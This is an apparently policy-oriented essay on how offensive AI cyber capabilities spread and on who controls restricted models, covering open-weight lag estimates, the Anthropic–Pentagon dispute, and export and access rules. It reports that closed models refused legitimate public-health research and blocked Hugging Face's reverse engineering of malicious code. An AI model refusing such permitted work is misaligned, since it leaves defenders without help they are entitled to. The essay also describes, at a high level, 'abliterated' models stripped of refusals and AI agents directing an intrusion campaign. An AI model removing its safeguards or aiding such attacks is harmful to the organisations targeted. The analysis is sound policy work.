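A restriction on one company's model prevents an attack only if the attacker cannot get similar help elsewhere. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the first rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, appeared only weeks later. It could also complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack.

### How a capability spreads

A rival laboratory can reach the same level of capability independently, as OpenAI did, because the leading companies use similar methods and chips. If the rival keeps its weights private and adds safeguards, the public still gets only part of that capability.

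An open-weight release widens access much further, because users can remove the safeguards. Peter Garraghan, the founder of Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, which somebody has altered to stop refusing requests. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under that search term.

Distillation lets a developer catch up without repeating all of a competitor's research. In April 2026, a White House memo accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*. The copy is usually incomplete, because it learns only from the original model's answers, and the original refuses some requests.

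A thief who stole a model's weights would get the whole model at once, though attempting this is much easier than succeeding. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike linked Chinese hackers to more than 58% of state-sponsored attacks aimed at technology companies, and said the hackers were particularly interested in AI.

Even if nobody leaks, copies or steals anything, the cost of training a model to a given level of capability keeps falling, so more organisations can afford to do it.

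### Cheaper training and richer leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain what falling costs do to the distance between leaders and followers. They write a model's performance, p, as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on computing for training. The function f_h converts that money into a number of calculations, and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts calculations into performance, and improves as researchers find better training methods.

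These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper each year, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). They also increase the performance a given budget can buy, so the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first (the performance effect).

Suppose a model can break into networks once its performance passes a certain level. In Pilz and colleagues' account, a company with an enormous budget reaches that level first. A medium-sized company follows when costs have fallen, and eventually an individual can afford such a model too. By then, the richest company has a much stronger model, which it might use to find and repair flaws before the individual's model can exploit them.

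Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years, and that the computation image-recognition methods needed halved every nine months. Together, these rates halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months. A capability that cost $100 million to train would cost about $28 million a year later and $1 million after about three and a half years. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell this fast, from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Language models may follow a different rate, but the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of GPT-3's cost two years earlier.

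The leader's advantage disappears on tasks where performance has an upper limit. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now adds almost no accuracy. A stronger model may also be a poor defence against a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an advanced protein model that cannot find a cure for a toxin designed with a less capable model. Some biological models don't need a rich developer. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

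### Four months, or seven

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses an index combining many benchmark tests to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months.

Epoch's definition of catching up favors open-weight models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grew to six months.

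In July 2026, AISI measured the lag on cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web page, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also ran GLM-5.2 ten times on The Last Ones, its simulated company network, where it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). AISI considers the evidence for this longer lag weaker, because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

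Other measurements give a similar range. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) compared models on a different index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly.

| Who measured | What the models did | Lag of open-weight models |
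|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb | A different combined index, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs, 2026 | About 7 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks, July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | Cyber tests of models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |

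AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models in cyber capabilities has shortened since 2025, while Epoch's estimate of their lag in general capabilities has grown slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025. Both estimates can be right, because open-weight developers may have made faster progress in computer security than in other areas.

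Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. AISI estimates that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable on this test, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

### Why a benchmark can give the wrong date

Epoch warns that its figure may understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Epoch also cannot score unreleased closed models, so the true frontier may be further ahead.

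An average is also a poor guide to a particular dangerous task. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3, its open-weight model from summer 2026, beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. But The Decoder reported that when AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks, it was far behind the leading American models, although it was better than any earlier open-weight model. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws from the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The leading American models averaged about 76% on it, and Kimi K3 failed at the hardest levels.

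Distillation may explain this uneven performance, according to The Decoder. If Claude answers questions about ordinary programming but refuses to write exploits, a developer that trains its own model on Claude's answers will get much more help with programming than with exploits. A safeguard on a closed model might therefore slow the spread of a dangerous skill as well as block individual requests.

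The published lags are also backward-looking, since they give the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model can match. A government deciding how long to restrict Mythos wants to know when somebody will match it. AISI cautions that GLM-5.2's results do not predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If that jump depended on a method nobody else has, the lag could be much longer than seven months.

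The gap could also be shorter. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, but a criminal group can spend months trying. Attackers may also build better software around a model, which makes it more dangerous without any change to the weights.

### A DeepSeek model in 14 countries

On 29 October 2026, CrowdStrike described an attack of this kind by a Chinese hacking group it calls Vapor Panda. The group had used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that directs AI agents, mainly with a DeepSeek model. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports that the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence and nuclear organisations.

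CrowdStrike said about 140 organisations were compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). This figure includes intrusions in which the company had only moderate confidence, and CrowdStrike confirmed the attackers' actions after the break-in at only nine organisations. A person still directed the operation, for example by telling the agents to look for machines without CrowdStrike's software. But the agents could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for someone typing.

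In one intrusion, the agents that planned the attack read about 1.4 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. At the rate AISI calculated for DeepSeek V4-Pro, this would cost about $17. The attackers may have paid a quite different amount, but a state-backed group can afford it.

A restriction on the strongest American models would not have stopped this operation. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through AISI's simulated network than a Claude model released seven months earlier. If Vapor Panda used a model like DeepSeek's, a well-designed tool and a competent operator made up for a fairly weak model. It is less clear that the operation depended on published weights. The Vanguard USA's account leaves open whether the group ran the model itself or used a hosted service, and the Chinese group that attacked about thirty targets in 2025 used Claude, a closed model.

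There are other signs that attackers are using open-weight models. According to OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malicious software. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, and the groups might have increased their attacks for other reasons too.

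### Are Chinese developers lengthening the lag?

In November 2026, a month after China proposed to ban exports of AI attack tools, the journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Chinese developers were holding back offensive cyber abilities. Alibaba launched the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In August, Z.ai had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights.

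Alibaba's decision not to publish its new model's weights is the most likely to slow the spread of the model's abilities, since nobody can download the weights. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, because a company that keeps its weights private can charge for every use.

The effect of Tencent's and Moonshot's changes depends on how they made them. If they trained the models to refuse cyber requests, users can undo that training fairly easily. If they removed offensive material from the training data, an attacker would have to train the model on it, which takes more skill and computing power. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called removing this material a good balance between cost and effectiveness but said "it's not perfect". A model that is excellent at ordinary programming may also work out a good deal of hacking by itself.

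An outside tester could learn more by giving Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro the same exploit tasks, then retraining the newer model on offensive material and testing it again. Ding and Anderson cite no such test. Even if the newer model did badly, attackers could keep using the old one, and any capable developer could end the delay for everyone by publishing an unrestricted model. The November report is therefore good evidence that policy has changed, but only weak evidence that the lag has grown.

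### Using the time to adapt

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that governments should expect dangerous capabilities to spread and should prepare during the delay before they do, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". The essay responds to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan to keep such capabilities from terrorists.

Toner distinguishes between restricting the frontier and restricting a fixed capability. A government that wants to watch the most advanced models can always look for the largest data centres. But a terrorist who wants to attack a power grid needs only a model good enough for the job, and that model may be several years old. She says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a powerful gaming computer only a couple of years later.

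She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner's suggestions for using the time include helping power and water companies rebuild their defences, adding the best AI models to widely used security software, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. She stresses that these are illustrations and that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. They add that controlling the spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers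 grows, and also blocks beneficial uses.

Toner still supports keeping the newest models private for months or years, because this makes the buffer longer. She admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, or if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking. She disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues mostly about whether a government should plan for the restriction to end.

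### Are chips still a chokepoint?

Supporters of non-proliferation can reply that Toner's comparison with ordinary soil goes too far, because training a frontier model requires a great many advanced chips, which only a few manufacturers can make. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary otherwise hostile to AI export controls, accepts that limits on chipmaking equipment have slowed China's access to advanced computing. It contrasts chips, which are heavy and hard to smuggle in bulk, with a trained model, which is only a file.

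Toner largely accepts this point about chips. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she agreed that China could not make chips to replace the hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips that the United Arab Emirates was reportedly due to receive. She thinks export controls can realistically reduce the number of developers able to build the largest data centres, but cannot stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement.

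Chip controls have the most effect before anyone has published the weights of a comparable model. A laboratory with half the chips it needs must wait until better methods halve the computation required, which took about nine months in image recognition. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another, can shorten this wait. Once a developer has published the weights, running the model takes far fewer chips than training it did, and a small group of attackers can rent them.

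Nuclear controls were hard to enforce even though they had a physical chokepoint. Kapoor and Narayanan note in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the controls required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

### What extra months are worth

Suppose that 100,000 computers have flaws that a restricted model can exploit, and that each break-in would cost the owner $10,000. If attackers got the model today, they would break into every computer and cause losses of $1 billion. Instead, the developer restricts the model, and each month the owners repair a fixed share, r, of the computers that are still vulnerable. If attackers get an equivalent model after m months, the harm avoided is

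$1 billion × (1 − (1 − r)^m)

All these numbers are invented, but they show how the value of a delay depends on the speed of repairs.

| Share repaired each month | Harm avoided in 4 months | In 7 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $39 million | $68 million | $114 million |
| 5% | $185 million | $302 million | $460 million |
| 10% | $344 million | $522 million | $718 million |
| 30% | $760 million | $918 million | $986 million |

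Extending the restriction from seven months to twelve avoids another $196 million of harm if owners repair 10% of the vulnerable computers each month. It avoids less than $70 million if they repair 30% a month, because most of the computers are already safe by the seventh month. It avoids less than $50 million if they repair 1% a month, because few computers are repaired during the extra five months.

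Faster repairs can prevent more harm than a longer restriction. Owners who repair 10% a month avoid more harm in four months than owners who repair 5% a month do in seven. A government with a limited budget might therefore do better to pay for repairs than to enforce the restriction for longer.

A restriction also has a cost each month it lasts. If lawful users lose $30 million a month and owners repair 30% of the vulnerable computers a month, the restriction is worth keeping for seven months, because the seventh month avoids $35 million of harm and the eighth only $25 million. If owners repair 10% a month, it is worth keeping for 12 months. If they repair 1% a month, even the first month avoids only $10 million of harm, so the restriction costs more than it saves unless somebody speeds up the repairs.

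In reality, owners tend to repair the easiest computers first, so the rate of repair falls over time. If owners never repaired 20,000 computers, attackers could still cause $200 million of harm, however long the delay. Programmers also keep writing software with new flaws, although they can use the restricted model to check it before release.

The formula does not suit defences that are useless until they are finished. A vaccine factory that takes 18 months to build would produce nothing during the window, whether it lasted seven months or twelve. A few more months could still be valuable for a nearly complete project, such as a system for screening DNA orders due to start in month eight.

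## Who gains and who loses when capabilities are reserved?

Restricting an AI capability gives someone control over it. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government each claimed the final say over how the US military could use Claude. Foreign governments, small companies and people investigating cyberattacks had to accept decisions that others made.

### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War were looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see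 how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

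On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also threatened to do almost the opposite by declaring Anthropic essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

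Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic's competitors gained from this. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. They also report that contractors became more cautious about Claude while public use of it surged.

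### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | Title 10 designation | Supply Chain Security Act designation |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
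| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it | Hegseth could reasonably fear that Claude would fail during an operation |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's only justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin wrote that the department could choose any supplier, but that the penalties violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and a fair process.

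The Washington court gave the government much more benefit of the doubt. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This seems a weak basis for fears about using Claude on a battlefield, because the agency was a public health body using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

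According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also pointed out that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. The same is true of nearly any software supplier. Other evidence was more specific to Anthropic, which had said that one possible operation would break its terms.

The second designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its supply chain. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

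On 20 November, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are broader than the two limits in the court record.

### Should a private company set the terms?

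Torenberg imagines a fast-food company that owns the atomic bomb in 1945. President Truman wants to buy two, but the company will sell him only a version that disarms itself over populated areas, while keeping unrestricted bombs for itself. Torenberg accepts that the US government will not always use a technology wisely, but he thinks anyone who objects to the government having the bomb must explain why somebody else deserves that power more.

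Ben Thompson, quoted in Smith's Noahpinion essay, argues for government control on democratic grounds, because the Department of War answers to an elected president and no voter chose Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a more practical case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but armed forces that depend on a product cannot let the supplier control how they lawfully use it.

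The story of the bomb doesn't fit the actual dispute well, because Anthropic had no switch to disarm anything and the Pentagon soon had eight other suppliers. The argument would be much stronger if only one company had a capability the country needed. Under the phrase "all lawful uses", the Pentagon also has some freedom to set its own limits, since it can rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons.

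Other critics worry more about a government that can punish a supplier for saying no. Anthropic says in its petition that the appeals ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties made a similar argument in a court filing. They warned that developers will have less reason to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can bring a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. One of Smith's readers pointed out that a Democratic president could use the same power against SpaceX or Palantir.

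The policy writer Dean Ball, also quoted by Smith, agrees with parts of both arguments. He thinks the military probably should not accept such terms from a company, and that companies probably should not try to set them. But he says the Pentagon should simply have cancelled the contract and explained why. That would have let Anthropic refuse and the Pentagon buy from another company.

Ball's remedy settles the dispute between buyer and seller but does little for people the government might put under surveillance. They would still need a law that binds every supplier and the department itself.

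### Allies who can lose access overnight

Foreign customers had no part in these arguments, but they faced the same uncertainty about supply. The June export order cut off the European Union's cybersecurity agency from Mythos. In her RUSI commentary, Louise Marie Hurel argues that the order showed allies how quickly they could lose a model they relied on. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit that month but, she reports, did not discuss the order. US and foreign technology and security executives drafted a letter asking the administration to lift the controls and to assess AI risks openly and scientifically in future.

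Some governments and companies want their own models. The European Commission has announced a plan that includes European AI tools and more computing infrastructure for frontier models. In Britain, a group that includes the arms manufacturers BAE Systems and Thales UK plans to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Hurel doubts that countries can become fully independent, but thinks American restrictions will make them more reluctant to rely on closed American models.

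Competitors also saw an opportunity. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download the day after the order, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Z.ai could hardly have trained a new model in a day, so the order probably affected how it marketed GLM-5.2 more than the model itself.

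Customers who switch to Chinese models may only exchange one dependence for another. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped to fund, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's main national model, Sea-Lion, is based on Qwen. An article in Lawfare compares these models to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once sold to poorer countries. Ethiopia, for example, needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its network.

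China's draft export rules made this risk more visible. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026) treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it could stop the flow of models but is not doing so. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Indian companies using DeepSeek and Qwen cannot be sure they will get future versions.

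An open-weight model is harder to take away from its users than a hosted one. The United States could cut off access to Fable in a day, but an Indian company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it whatever China decides. If China withheld the next version, the company would fall behind gradually and have time to look for a replacement.

#### What would reassure an ally?

Hurel wants governments and developers to agree on published rules for access, written so that other countries can adopt them. Allies would then know how to qualify. They could plan around published rules much more easily than around a secret list, though Washington could still change the rules.

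A standing guarantee would go further. The partners that helped pay for the F-35 have something like this, since a single authorisation covers exports to them. A similar arrangement for AI might have kept the European agency connected in June. It would still depend on American goodwill, because the United States could expel a country from it, as it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme.

Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe. A lawsuit might help in a long dispute, but a hospital under attack needs its tools the same day. The June order ended after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it.

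### The investigators at Hugging Face

American organisations can also lack the tools they need. In July 2026, closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents, so it had to turn to open-weight models. According to CBS News, the blocked work was reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without documentation.

This is one case, and the report does not show how much time the investigators lost or how well the open-weight models performed. But it could easily happen again, because someone studying malicious code asks much the same questions as an attacker who wants to improve it.

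Trusted-access programmes are the developers' main answer. They should work for an organisation that joins before an attack, but they are less useful to one that applies during an attack. Even Anthropic's two-day target for processing defensive applications is a long time with an intruder inside the network. Developers could approve victims faster, but attackers would then have a reason to pose as victims.

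The terms of access can also be unclear for independent evaluators. Hurel reports that some security researchers with special access do not know what they have received or how freely they may test it. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks them to give evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the term. RUSI has helped to develop a scheme that matches levels of access to security risks. If developers adopted it, evaluators could tell whether a test had been thorough, though developers might still decide who gets access.

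### The letter on open weights

The investigators at Hugging Face had an alternative because other companies had published their models' weights. On 24 July 2026, more than 70 companies urged American policymakers not to ban such models. The August version of their letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI, Meta and Hugging Face.

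The companies admit that nobody can control a model's weights once they are published and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers find flaws a developer misses. They also warn that if everyone relies on a few closed models, one failure could affect a large part of the economy. Customers who run their own models keep control of their data and cannot be locked into one supplier. The companies want lawmakers to respond to "real and demonstrated harms" and avoid premature restrictions.

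Many of the signatories have a financial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers that can run them. Anthropic, which did not sign, has the opposite interest because it sells access to closed models. Some people had accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

Amodei replied within days that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would not stop criminals. He proposed denying China advanced chips, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

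He disagreed with the letter mainly about who benefits from wide access. In biology, he argued, a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. The letter's strongest examples come from computer security, where repairs are much faster, so both sides may be right about the cases they have in mind.

They disagree more about what should happen before anyone is harmed. A compulsory test achieves little unless a developer has to fix or withhold a model that fails it, so Amodei's proposal could keep some open-weight models off the market without banning them all. Supporters of the letter could reasonably call this a premature restriction, but once a model is published, nobody can recall it, even if it demonstrably causes harm.

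*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends rigorously assessing each model's risks before choosing how openly to release it. This would spare most open-weight models from restriction, since they are not especially dangerous, and would let a developer host a riskier model before releasing its weights. Somebody would still have to judge the assessment. If the developer judges its own model, outsiders may not trust a decision to publish, and if a government does, small developers will want to know the rules in advance.

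### Rules that only some companies have read

Small developers already have reason to complain about secret rules. The White House finished its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models in August 2026 and showed it to selected technology companies, but did not publish it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from those meetings. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework.

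A company that has read the framework can plan its tests and launch date around the government's review. A start-up that hasn't may discover late that the government expects access to its model for up to 30 days, or that customers want to know why it skipped the review. It could lose sales to a larger competitor even if its model is just as safe.

So far this argument is mostly about what could happen, since the coalition has not shown that any company lost business. The framework is also voluntary. A developer whose models are far below the frontier can probably ignore it, though one whose models are near the classified threshold can't be as sure of that.

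Hurel also warns that a place on the government's list of trusted partners may be so valuable to large companies that they will change their products to please officials. Each company negotiates alone, and one that the government has just designated a supply chain risk cannot easily refuse what officials ask. With a shared standard, companies could all cite the same published rule when an official asked for more.

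Publishing the procedure, but not the tests themselves, would address most of the complaint about competition while reducing security only slightly. Large companies would keep some advantage because they can afford more lawyers and testers, but they would no longer be the only ones who knew the procedure.

### Appeals and expiry dates

Published criteria are of limited use to a company that thinks an official has misapplied them, unless it can appeal and get a decision before the damage is done. Anthropic waited almost six months for Lin's final ruling.

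Independent review also depends on how closely the reviewer looks at the evidence. Lin examined the government's reasons and found little to support them, whereas the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. The former officials say an agency should identify a specific threat, weigh the consequences, consider alternatives and write down its reasoning before it acts. A judge would then have a record to examine, and officials would find it harder to invent a justification afterwards.

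Hurel also suggests borrowing time-limited access from information security. If a restriction had an expiry date, officials would have to decide again whether its benefits justified its drawbacks. This suits AI because an open-weight model may match the restricted one within months, and the restriction would then mostly burden people who obey it.

But an expiry date does not guarantee that a restriction will end. The ban on exporting the F-22 expired with each year's defence budget, and Congress renewed it every time until the production line closed. An expiry date would be more useful if officials had to publish evidence before each renewal, such as how far open-weight models had advanced and how many approved defenders were still waiting for access.
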